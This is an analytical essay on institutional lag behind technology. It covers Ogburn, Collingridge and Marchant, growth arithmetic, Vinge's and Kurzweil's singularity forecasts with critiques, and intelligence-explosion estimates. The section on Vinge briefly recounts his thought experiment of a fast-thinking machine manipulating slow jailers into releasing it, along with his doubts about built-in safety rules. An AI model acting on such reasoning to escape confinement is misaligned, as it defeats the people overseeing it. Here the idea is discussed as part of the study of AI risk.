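# Institutional adaptation and the speed of AI-driven change

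## What does it mean for institutions to fall behind technology?

Institutional adaptation is the process by which laws, governments, economic arrangements and social customs adjust to new conditions. It has drawn fresh attention because artificial intelligence (AI) may change those conditions much faster than earlier technologies did. An institution here is a lasting set of formal or informal rules that shapes how people deal with one another, together with the bodies that apply those rules. Examples include unemployment insurance, marriage, the patent system and the courts.

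These rules include both formal governance and cultural norms, and either can go out of date. Formal governance consists of written rules that an authority can enforce, such as statutes, regulations, court rulings and treaties. Cultural norms are shared expectations about behavior that people enforce through approval and disapproval, without the state. For example, a statute that forbids a hospital to sell patient records is formal governance, while the expectation that a colleague will admit that a chatbot wrote her report is a norm in some offices.

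Institutional lag is the time between a technological change and an institutional response that deals with its effects. A lag matters more when more happens during it. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which both took generations. If AI brought a change of that size within a decade or two, delays that societies once absorbed could last for most of the transition.

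### The idea of lag from Ogburn to Marchant

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave this delay its best-known name, cultural lag, in 1922. He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines) from "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and policies people use to adjust to material conditions. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first, followed by a period of maladjustment until adaptive culture catches up.

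Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had been injured through a fellow worker's fault. These rules did little harm in small workshops, where accidents were few, but much more in railways and steel mills, where accidents were common. No accident statistics existed for the early period, so Ogburn applied a later death rate to the industrial workforce of 1870 to estimate that about 3,500 men died that year. He concluded that the country had needed workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit, since sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most of the industrial states had it by 1915, a lag of about half a century.

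Germany had a working scheme in 1884, so ignorance explains little of the delay. Ogburn pointed to legislatures that met only every two years and to the time a democracy takes to get used to a proposal. He also noted that factory workers needed the change, but society as a whole had to agree to it. Courts also struck down early statutes in Maryland, Montana and New York. Ogburn acknowledged a weakness in his method, which is that dating the start of a lag requires deciding when the old rule stopped being good enough, often a matter of opinion. The fact that a legislature ignored a proposed reform does not prove that a lag exists.

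David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to decide how to change it. By the time the harms are clear, firms and households have adapted to the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Passing laws faster would not solve this problem, because lawmakers would still know too little about the harms early on.

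Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that Collingridge put much of his effort into keeping decisions correctable, by keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and watching for errors. This differs somewhat from the reading of the policy writer Adam Thierer, on the blog Technology Liberation Front, who sees the dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies pre-emptively while they are young. The dilemma is also not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, compares it with four decades of experience and finds many risks that governments did bring under control. Civil aviation became steadily safer, and cars were made cleaner, though only after millions of dirty ones had reached the road. The article counts such a late response as a success only where nature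 can tolerate the delay.

Larry Downes, a lawyer and business consultant, made speed central to the discussion. "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally," he wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009). Selby's (2010) review traces the line to a book from 1998. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. Ogburn had already expected something like this from invention because, as the memorial essay *William Fielding Ogburn* explains, the more elements a culture contains, the more ways there are to combine them. In *Dog Bites Man*, Downes (2008) argued that the law is slow by design. Legislatures deliberate to curb passion and overreaction, while judges fit old precedents to new facts, and this works well as long as society changes gradually.

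The law of disruption is a poor measure of how fast technology and institutions change. Many technologies improve slowly, and legal systems sometimes change quickly. No American state had a general workers' compensation law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 had one by the end of 1921. The law is more useful as a warning about what happens if technology does outpace institutions.

In 2011, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made the fullest case that law has fallen behind technology. This is called the pacing problem, which he described to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. His first argument is that many statutes are written as if circumstances won't change. In 1990, for example, Congress tied the states' clean-up duties to the ozone limit then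 in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit that limit every five years. The agency changed the limit in 1997, and extensive litigation followed. His second argument is that legal institutions are slowing down, mainly because agencies must produce more and more analysis before a rule can survive in court. He conceded that researchers dispute the extent of this slowdown.

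In one of his examples, a law fell behind by being too strict, although people usually think of a lag as too little regulation. A 1958 clause in American food law banned any additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, which made the clause unworkable, but Congress did not update it until 1996.

Marchant saw two basic options, slowing the technology down or making the legal system adapt faster. Judging from history, he thought the first was highly unlikely for any technology with economic or military value, so he turned to the second. Margan, writing in the actuaries' magazine *Contingencies* in 2025, considers the same two options and also chooses faster legal adaptation. Some critics deny that law should try to keep pace at all, and even writers who accept the problem see a danger in haste. *Law Proofing the Future*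 (2026) describes lawmakers caught between regulating without the facts and doing nothing. Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem are both still in everyday use in AI policy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses them together to explain why proposals for governing AI have multiplied and are hard to judge.

### Where the time goes

"The law is slow" covers several delays with different causes. Someone has to notice that a technology is having an effect. A legislature, agency or court then has to decide what to do. Applying the decision also takes time, as officials write guidance and firms change their procedures. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, postpones its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement takes longer still. In 2001, an American appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier, a gap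 the judges said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

Economists have long divided delays into stages. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman split the lag in economic policy into the time from need to recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. He argued that if payments to the unemployed rise automatically when people lose their jobs, nobody has to recognise a recession first, and good administration can make the delay between recognition and action negligible. Little can be done about the delay between action and effect. Friedman added that accurate forecasting could make the recognition lag negative, but that forecasters' record gave no reason to count on it.

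Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies the same approach to embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that sense and act in the physical world. Liu distinguishes three lags and proposes a way to time each.

| Lag | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Robots are deployed and tasks change | Reliable data show it |
| Institutional | Officials verify the signal | A substantive response begins |
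| Distributive | Wages, hours or regional employment measurably change | Support reaches the people affected |

A warehouse example shows why the observational lag usually comes first. Mobile robots take over carrying goods, while the staff still pick and pack. Everyone keeps their job, so employment statistics don't change, even though the content of the work and the hours the firm needs may have changed a good deal.

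Suppose the robots arrive in January 2027 and reliable figures appear in July 2028. The observational lag is 18 months. A ministry opens a formal review in March 2029, so the institutional lag is 8 months. According to the figures, working hours began to fall in January 2028, and the first wage support reaches workers in January 2030, so the distributive lag is 24 months. Adding the three lags gives 50 months, which overstates the 36-month delay because the distributive lag overlaps with the other two.

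Besides speed, Liu would record what share of robot deployments the reporting covers, because a government can react promptly to the few robots it knows about and miss the rest.

The hardest choice in measuring a lag is deciding which institutional response ends it. Liu treats a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, starts a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count. This defines the end of a lag more firmly than Ogburn did, but it is lenient about formal reviews, which can run for years and change nothing. The framework is so far a proposal. Liu reports no measured lags for any sector and acknowledges that data on robots running general-purpose AI models remain limited.

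### What a fixed delay costs when change speeds up

A little arithmetic shows why the speed of technology matters even if institutions get no slower. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every D years, and a law takes effect L years after its drafters fixed their picture of the technology. The number of doublings that fit into the delay is L/D, so by the time the law arrives the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(L/D). For a law that takes 40 months:

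| Doubling time (D) | Growth by the time the law arrives | Delay that would hold growth to 1.3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 times | 40 months |
| 2 years | 3.2 times | 8 months |
| 1 year | 10 times | 4 months |
| 6 months | 100 times | 2 months |

Only the ratio of L to D matters, so halving the doubling time has the same effect as doubling the length of the legislative process. Time spent noticing the change adds to the delay. If the doubling time is one year, ten extra months before anyone starts drafting increase the factor from 10 to 18.

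A constant time lag can widen the gap between institutions and technology in both absolute and relative terms. Suppose a measure of technology starts at 1 and doubles every year, and each law takes about 3.3 years to pass. A law written for level 1 arrives at level 10, its successor, written for level 10, arrives at level 100, and the next arrives at level 1,000. Each law is out of date by the same factor of ten, but the absolute gap grows from 9 to 90 to 900. If the doubling time also shrinks, the factor grows too. When the doubling time falls from a year to six months, a legislature that works as fast as it always did goes from being ten times behind to a hundred times behind.

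The formula assumes that drafters write laws for the technology that exists at the time. A law that correctly anticipates growth, or that states a general duty and leaves the details for later, can suit the technology even if it takes effect late.

How far law falls behind also depends on how technological change is measured. Marchant's evidence of acceleration included worldwide patent applications, which grew by 4.7 per cent a year between 1995 and 2005; computing power, which doubled about every two years; and the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell 100,000-fold over a decade. At those rates, during the 40 months a law might take to pass, patent applications would grow about 1.2-fold and computing power about 3-fold, while sequencing costs would fall about 46-fold. All three measures describe technological change in roughly the same era, but none counts anything that a law would regulate.

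A measure of technological progress can easily grow faster than the range of things that need regulating. A new technology often does harm through old channels, such as combustion fumes or toxic waste, which existing rules may already cover. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Similarly, an AI model that scores ten times higher on a test does not create ten times as many kinds of dispute for courts to settle.

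A robot count can also understate how much work has changed. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, according to figures Liu cites, but that number doesn't cover which tasks the robots perform or what has happened to the wages and hours of the people working alongside them. If a software update let the warehouse robots pick and pack as well as carry, the count would stay the same, but the work of everyone in the building would change.

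## What did Vinge and Kurzweil claim about the singularity, and what place did they leave for law and custom?

A legislature that moves ten or a hundred times slower than technology can in principle still see what it needs to regulate. Since the 1950s, a few mathematicians and engineers have suggested that technology might one day change too fast even for that. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, his colleague Stan Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0.

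The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965, starting from an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI taking over the work of improving AI. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not show the mechanism is wrong.

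### Vinge's runaway

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He quoted both men and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge saw greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He used the term for the hypothesised point at which such intelligence makes change too fast and deep for earlier expectations to hold.

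He listed four ways of getting there:

- Engineers build a computer that is superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up" together with its users.
- People become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

All but the last depend largely on computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on that trend. Because AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

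The runaway follows Good's reasoning that if greater intelligence speeds up progress, and progress includes making still greater intelligence, each round should take less time than the one before. Vinge drew an analogy with natural selection. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because changes have to be tested in the real world. People can try out a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would make the new era as different from human history as people are from other animals. Vinge thought this might overturn all the previous rules "in the blink of an eye".

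The analogy supports much faster thinking more than it supports much faster progress in general. An engineer who has simulated a bridge still has to pour the concrete, and researchers still have to test a new drug on patients for months. Vinge did not estimate how much of progress consists of such waiting, which is a central issue in current models of an intelligence explosion.

Vinge did say what would count against his prediction. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, computers at the time might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex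 chips, and the runaway would never start. Computing kept getting cheaper, so this sign did not appear. Even so, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one of several scenarios, the one in which exponential hardware growth lasts long enough.

### Why Vinge expected laws and customs to fail

Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. "Passing laws, or having customs" that forbid such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. In this argument, formal governance and cultural norms both fail because they restrain only the people who accept them, which leaves the advantage to those who don't.

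Vinge used the same reasoning against rules built into the machines. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would build the unrestricted one. He also didn't trust physical confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly. During a jailer's eight-hour shift, the prisoner would have about 900 years of thinking time to come up with helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

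The argument from competition is strong where the advantage is large, many groups can pursue it and cheating is hard to detect. It is weaker for technologies that only a few organisations can afford to build, because both a government and its rivals can find those organisations. It also concerns only whether a ban can hold forever. A treaty that delayed superhuman AI by fifteen years and then collapsed would fail by Vinge's standard, but those fifteen years could matter a great deal to institutions that need time to adjust.

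Vinge thought people could still influence how the singularity began. Small things set off even the largest avalanche, he wrote, and people are free to choose the initial conditions, although it may be unclear which nudge is the right one. He wanted more attention given to what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to make people more capable. He suggested mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, network access away from the desk, and software that would help a group think better than its members could alone. One such project was to invent new "Rules of Order" for human-machine teams. He meant this for working groups, and warned that in politics the same software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

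Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building separate machine minds, but he could not say that it was. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" that still had an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might lack that tendency.

In a parenthesis, Vinge also described a future without superhuman minds, in which technology would produce a glut of riches "never properly absorbed". He took the idea from a 1969 book by the biologist Gunther Stent. This passage is closer to the problem of institutional lag than most of the essay. Families, firms and courts absorb technology at human speed, so lags would accumulate in a world with a great deal of new technology and only ordinary human minds. Vinge did think that ideas were reaching the general culture faster, in about eighteen months rather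 than decades, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for his work on text and speech recognition, arrived at the singularity by extrapolating trends. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies better tools for making the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the extra money speeds up its development further.

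His mathematical model is short. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(kt). If total spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate n, the equation becomes dW/dt = ke^(nt)W. Its solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil printed simplifies to something slower, but his assumptions do give the double exponential.)

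This model depends on the assumption that each additional unit of computing power adds as much knowledge as the last. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, growth slows. For example, if knowledge accumulated at a rate proportional to the square root of V, then with constant spending it would grow only as the square of time, which is not explosive growth.

Kurzweil accepted that any single method, or "paradigm" as he calls it, follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. He claimed that when one method levels off another takes over, which keeps the overall trend exponential. On this view, Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is only the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In his plot of 49 machines from across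 the twentieth century, the computing speed a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

He then made a much broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the first 100 years' worth would take only 25 years. These figures come from counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then counts as ten years at double speed, the second as ten years at four times the speed, and so on. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the totals are lower:

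| Calendar years after 2000 | Years of progress, each decade at its final rate | Years of progress, continuous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20 | 14 |
| 11–20 | 40 | 29 |
| 21–25 | 40 | 24 |
| Total after 25 years | 100 | 67 |
| Total after 100 years | 20,460 | about 14,800 |

The choice hardly matters for the century as a whole, since either total is enormous, but it moves the end of the first 100 years of progress from 2025 to about 2030.

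A doubling every decade is modest on the timescale of lawmaking, since it comes to a factor of only 1.3 over the 40 months a law might take. But Kurzweil's most recent figure for computing is a doubling every sixteen months, which comes to a factor of 5.7 over the same period. On his numbers, an agency that regulates computing power directly therefore has a much harder job than one that regulates new products in general.

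### Keeping up by merging with machines

Kurzweil said in 2001 that growth rates in the singularity would stay finite, "albeit extraordinarily large", and would look like a rupture only from a present-day point of view. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered a critical essay by the writer Kevin Kelly and explained that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

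Kurzweil placed the singularity in 2045. In a question-and-answer text for his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he described it as the point where progress becomes too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. His optimism rests mostly on his expectation that people will be enhanced by then, first through devices that link the brain to computers and later through tiny robots in the bloodstream. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will start connecting the upper layers of the brain to the cloud during the 2030s and will have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. As the change happens, he writes, "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt".

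Kurzweil also expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, a date he has given since 1999. The machine would pass if a judge exchanging text messages with it could not tell it from a person.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's reasoning for a singularity in 2045 as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much computation would disrupt society. For the hardware part, in 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains in about 2049. He worried little about errors in the estimate, because the dates would slip by nine years if the brain were a thousand times more complex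 than he supposed, and by about 24 if it were a billion times more complex.

Those short delays depend on the doubling time continuing to shrink, and Kurzweil's own later numbers suggest that it has not. According to him, a dollar in the early 2020s bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, compared with one a year in 2001. The 2024 chart shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth, whereas in 2001 he stressed that the line curved upwards. His main forecast, that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, has held up well, but the additional acceleration has not appeared. At a steady sixteen months per doubling, a billionfold error would delay the dates by 40 years.

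The software has also developed differently from how Kurzweil expected. In 2001 he thought the most compelling route to machine intelligence was to copy the design of the brain, with the help of scanning robots in its capillaries by about 2030. In his 2024 book he credits the recent breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data. A forecaster can be roughly right about when a technology will arrive but wrong about how it will be built, which regulators usually need to know.

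### Kurzweil on regulation and giving technology up

The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* that people should give up some technologies because self-replicating machines and engineered germs were too dangerous. Kurzweil rejected broad forms of this idea, which is called relinquishment. He argued that nanotechnology, for example, results from a thousand separate efforts to make things smaller, so there is no single project to cancel. He thought a ban would also deprive cancer patients of treatments, be "economic suicide" for a country competing with others, and drive the work underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people. He wrote that stopping the advance of technology would mean repealing capitalism.

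He accepted narrower limits. One was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists agree not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another was to make self-replicating devices fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators to oversee the field, engineers to develop defences for each technology, and police to use computer-assisted surveillance, although he recognised that this would strain privacy. He saw a valuable role for what he called a constructive Luddite movement. His scheme therefore has a place for professional norms, public criticism and formal governance, as long as they steer technology and do not try to stop it.

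Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus. People once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences kept up and the damage stayed small relative to the benefits. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that society would respond far more seriously to something lethal. His argument is only partly reassuring, because programmers learned to deal with viruses by repairing the damage from thousands of small attacks, and they could not learn that way from a technology whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

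Kurzweil was much more confident that regulation would not slow technology down. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) lists government regulation among the criticisms to answer, with a subsection headed "The Unbearable Slowness of Social Institutions". *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"* (2005), a post on the blog Fight Aging!, quotes the core of his answer, which is that technology grew exponentially through a period of extensive regulation, so nothing "short of a worldwide totalitarian state" would hold back the forces behind it. The blog, which covers extending healthy life from a libertarian view, was skeptical.

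Kurzweil kept to this position. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of a talk he gave that year, reports that over dinner afterwards he predicted that strict American rules on stem cells would not delay breakthroughs, because researchers could work abroad or find technical ways around them. He was proved right in 2006, when a Japanese team reported turning ordinary mouse cells into something like embryonic stem cells without using an embryo. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he pointed out that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression affected the growth of computing power. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reports that in January 2020 he compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around.

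The computing curve is weak evidence about regulation, however, because few governments tried to limit how much calculation a dollar could buy, and wars led them to spend more on it. Medicine is a better test because the state can keep inventions from being used. In an essay for Edge, a website that publishes scientists' opinions, Kurzweil complained that the authorities give too much weight to a few publicised deaths and too little to the millions of people waiting for gene therapy. He wanted the President of the United States to lead a change in public attitudes to risk. If law and opinion can keep treatments from millions of people, his comparison of them to stones in a stream holds only if regulation delays particular uses without changing the general trend. In that case, institutions still have considerable influence over how soon people feel the effects.

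### Would human institutions survive?

Vinge and Kurzweil agree that superhuman intelligence is coming, that competition drives it and that bans will not work. They disagree about whether there is any continuity between the world before superhuman intelligence and after it.

Vinge saw no guarantee that people would have any say in what followed the singularity. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and he took the possibility of human extinction seriously. Even the happiest outcome unsettled him, because minds could then copy themselves, merge and divide. Contracts, votes and criminal trials all assume separate persons who last, and Vinge thought ordinary ideas of good and evil rest on the same assumption. He did expect some kind of ethics to survive, and mentioned a rule he remembered from Good, "Treat your inferiors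 as you would be treated by your superiors." The rule is a cultural norm rather than a law, and Vinge conceded that it was hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it.

Kurzweil sees a single civilisation, already part human and part machine, continuing. The new intelligence would be human in the relevant sense because it would descend from human designs, and it would serve the needs of people who chose to remain biological with trivial effort. On this view, institutions would need better forecasts more than replacement. In 2001 Kurzweil complained that the Federal Reserve and the American social security system planned for steady growth when they should have planned for accelerating growth. He also expected recessions to become shallow and short, which the financial crisis of 2008 did not bear out.

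Kurzweil's 2005 book argued that AI built into people's bodies and brains "will reflect our values because it will be us", and that an open free market was the best way to secure this. Whether human values carry over in this way depends on who gets enhanced and when. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* asks "which of us?", since the wealthy and powerful would come first, and the rest later if the first group allowed it. By Kurzweil's logic, the review adds, nuclear weapons would need no regulation, since "we" build and control those too. The objection is serious because, if enhancement spread over twenty years, a legislature would spend that time making rules for two populations with very different abilities, and Kurzweil does not explain how it would do so.

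Some of the slowness of courts and parliaments is also deliberate, as Downes pointed out, and smarter participants would not necessarily want to remove it. When someone asked at the 2005 talk whether anything would or should remain slow, Kurzweil paused for a long time, then answered that even meditation would go faster. By 2024 he was at least more conditional about the outcome. He writes that life will improve profoundly by 2045 if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and that human survival is in question if they fail. This gives institutions a much larger role than the comparison to stones in a stream did.

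### Objections and replies

CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, calculates that 20,000 years of progress in a century implies growth of 7 per cent a year. If that rate had always applied, the ten years from 1992 to 2002 would have contained as much progress as all of history before them, an implication the post describes as absurd. Kurzweil's belief that growth was slower in the past partly answers this objection. He put the whole twentieth century at about 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Even so, the 1990s would account for between 29 and 40 per cent of the progress in a century that also produced antibiotics, air travel and nuclear power.

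An article in TCS Daily (2005) made the claim testable. If innovation drives productivity and the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should have risen from 3.5 per cent a year to 7 per cent in the decade to 2015 and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. Average American income would now be above $250,000 in 2005 dollars. The inference was fair, since Kurzweil himself had written that the economy's underlying growth rate would double about every ten years. But American labour productivity grew far more slowly, by roughly 2 per cent a year or less over both decades.

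Kurzweil's usual defence is that official statistics miss improvements in quality. He cited the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils, who estimated that goods were getting better by 1.5 per cent a year when the official figures allowed for 0.5. Correcting for that adds one percentage point, which is far too little to raise 2 per cent to 14. The statistics also miss new kinds of product, but these would have to account for most economic growth to close the gap. It is more likely that overall progress never doubled every decade, or that technology improved much faster than people put it to use.

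The choice of milestones is a separate problem. Kurzweil's charts show the time between major events, from the first life to the computer, shrinking steadily towards the present. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed one of his lists, which came from the researcher Theodore Modis. The events turn out not to follow an exponential curve at all. They fit a hyperbola almost perfectly:

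rate of major shifts per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula gives about one major shift per millennium around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. Unlike an exponential, it has a mathematical singularity, in 2029. A list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently gives 2027 for the singularity.

This is less impressive than it looks. The formula puts each milestone about halfway between the previous one and 2029. Anyone who picks turning points at shorter and shorter intervals toward the present will produce that pattern, with a singularity near the date they made the list. Panov used different sources, but he looked back from almost the same moment as Kurzweil, so the agreement between their dates is weak confirmation. Korotayev's better evidence is world population, a measured quantity. It followed a similar curve for centuries, with a singularity near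 2027, but its growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since.

Korotayev himself reads the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will begin to slow rather than explode. The formula is already hard to defend, because by the end of 2026 it requires about one shift on the scale of the industrial revolution every year.

Critics also accuse Kurzweil of choosing only technologies that suit him. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes both this charge and a reader's complaint that people who make it seldom give examples. Examples are easy to find, such as airliners, which fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil seems to have accepted the criticism, at least in his wording. In 2001 he applied his law "to all of technology", while in 2024 he wrote that information technologies like computing get exponentially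 cheaper. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it supports claims about progress in general only if information technology takes over the rest of the economy.

In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil to mean that progress doubles in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5, so that after fifteen rounds a doubling takes less than a day. Progress would then become infinite after 28 years. But Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which produces fast growth that never becomes infinite in a finite time. On that assumption, successive blocks of 20 years' progress at the initial rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years.

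The main uncertainty is whether a new paradigm will always arrive when the old one runs out. Kurzweil's evidence is that this has happened four times in computing, which is a small sample. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. In his 2024 book, the transistor's successors are still in the future. Computing power has kept getting cheaper without them, so the trend has held up better than his explanation that new paradigms sustain it.

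Bactra's *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, makes a different objection, that the singularity has already happened. It was the industrial revolution, which was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially and made long-range prediction fail, daily life changed beyond recognition, and people became bound up with machines. The period also produced markets and modern bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people. The economic historian DeLong applies the idea to a longer period with two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns.

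Vinge would answer that no superhuman mind was involved, and he considers such a mind essential to a singularity. His view is closer to Shalizi's than it seems, though, because one of his four routes was a large network that becomes superhuman together with its users, and Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies come close to that description. Markets and bureaucracies are also institutions. On Shalizi's account, new rules and organisations were a large part of the great transformation, rather than only a late response to it by law and custom.

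If the industrial revolution is the right precedent, it counts against Vinge's expectation that all the old rules must go. Courts and parliaments survived it, and countries added factory inspectors, trade unions and workers' compensation, though often decades late. But they had well over a century to adapt. A transition of the same depth that started in the 2020s and finished by Kurzweil's date of 2045 would give institutions about twenty years, less than half the lag Ogburn found for workers' compensation alone.

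## How much faster could AI make change?

A transition that ended in 2045 would already rush most institutions, and some recent work expects change to come faster than that. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do researchers' work, a century's worth of technological progress will probably take less than ten years. Their argument starts from the amount of research the world does, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil based their forecasts on hardware trends and superhuman minds.

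### A century of progress in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI's capacity for research grows much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the rate from two trends. The first is the falling cost of inference, which means running a trained model. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about 4 cents. They estimate that inference generally gets ten times cheaper each year. The second is the supply of computing power for running models, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a 25-fold yearly increase in the number of AI workers of a given skill level that companies could run.

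This leaves out improvements in the models themselves. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. Techniques that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, contribute perhaps another factor of three.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing some 600 times faster than human effort. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human effort about every eighteen years, a ratio of roughly 80, which is still large enough for their argument.

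Fast growth in the AI research workforce has little effect on overall progress while AI does only a small share of the work. The turning point is parity, when AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that research requires and contribute as much as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades and think it could come well within one. Suppose the AI workforce starts out equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers, and there are around ten million human researchers. At 25-fold growth a year, the AI workforce would match the human one in about 17 months. At fivefold growth, it would take just under three years.

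They then ask how much research it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. In their model, discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Given these diminishing returns, total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

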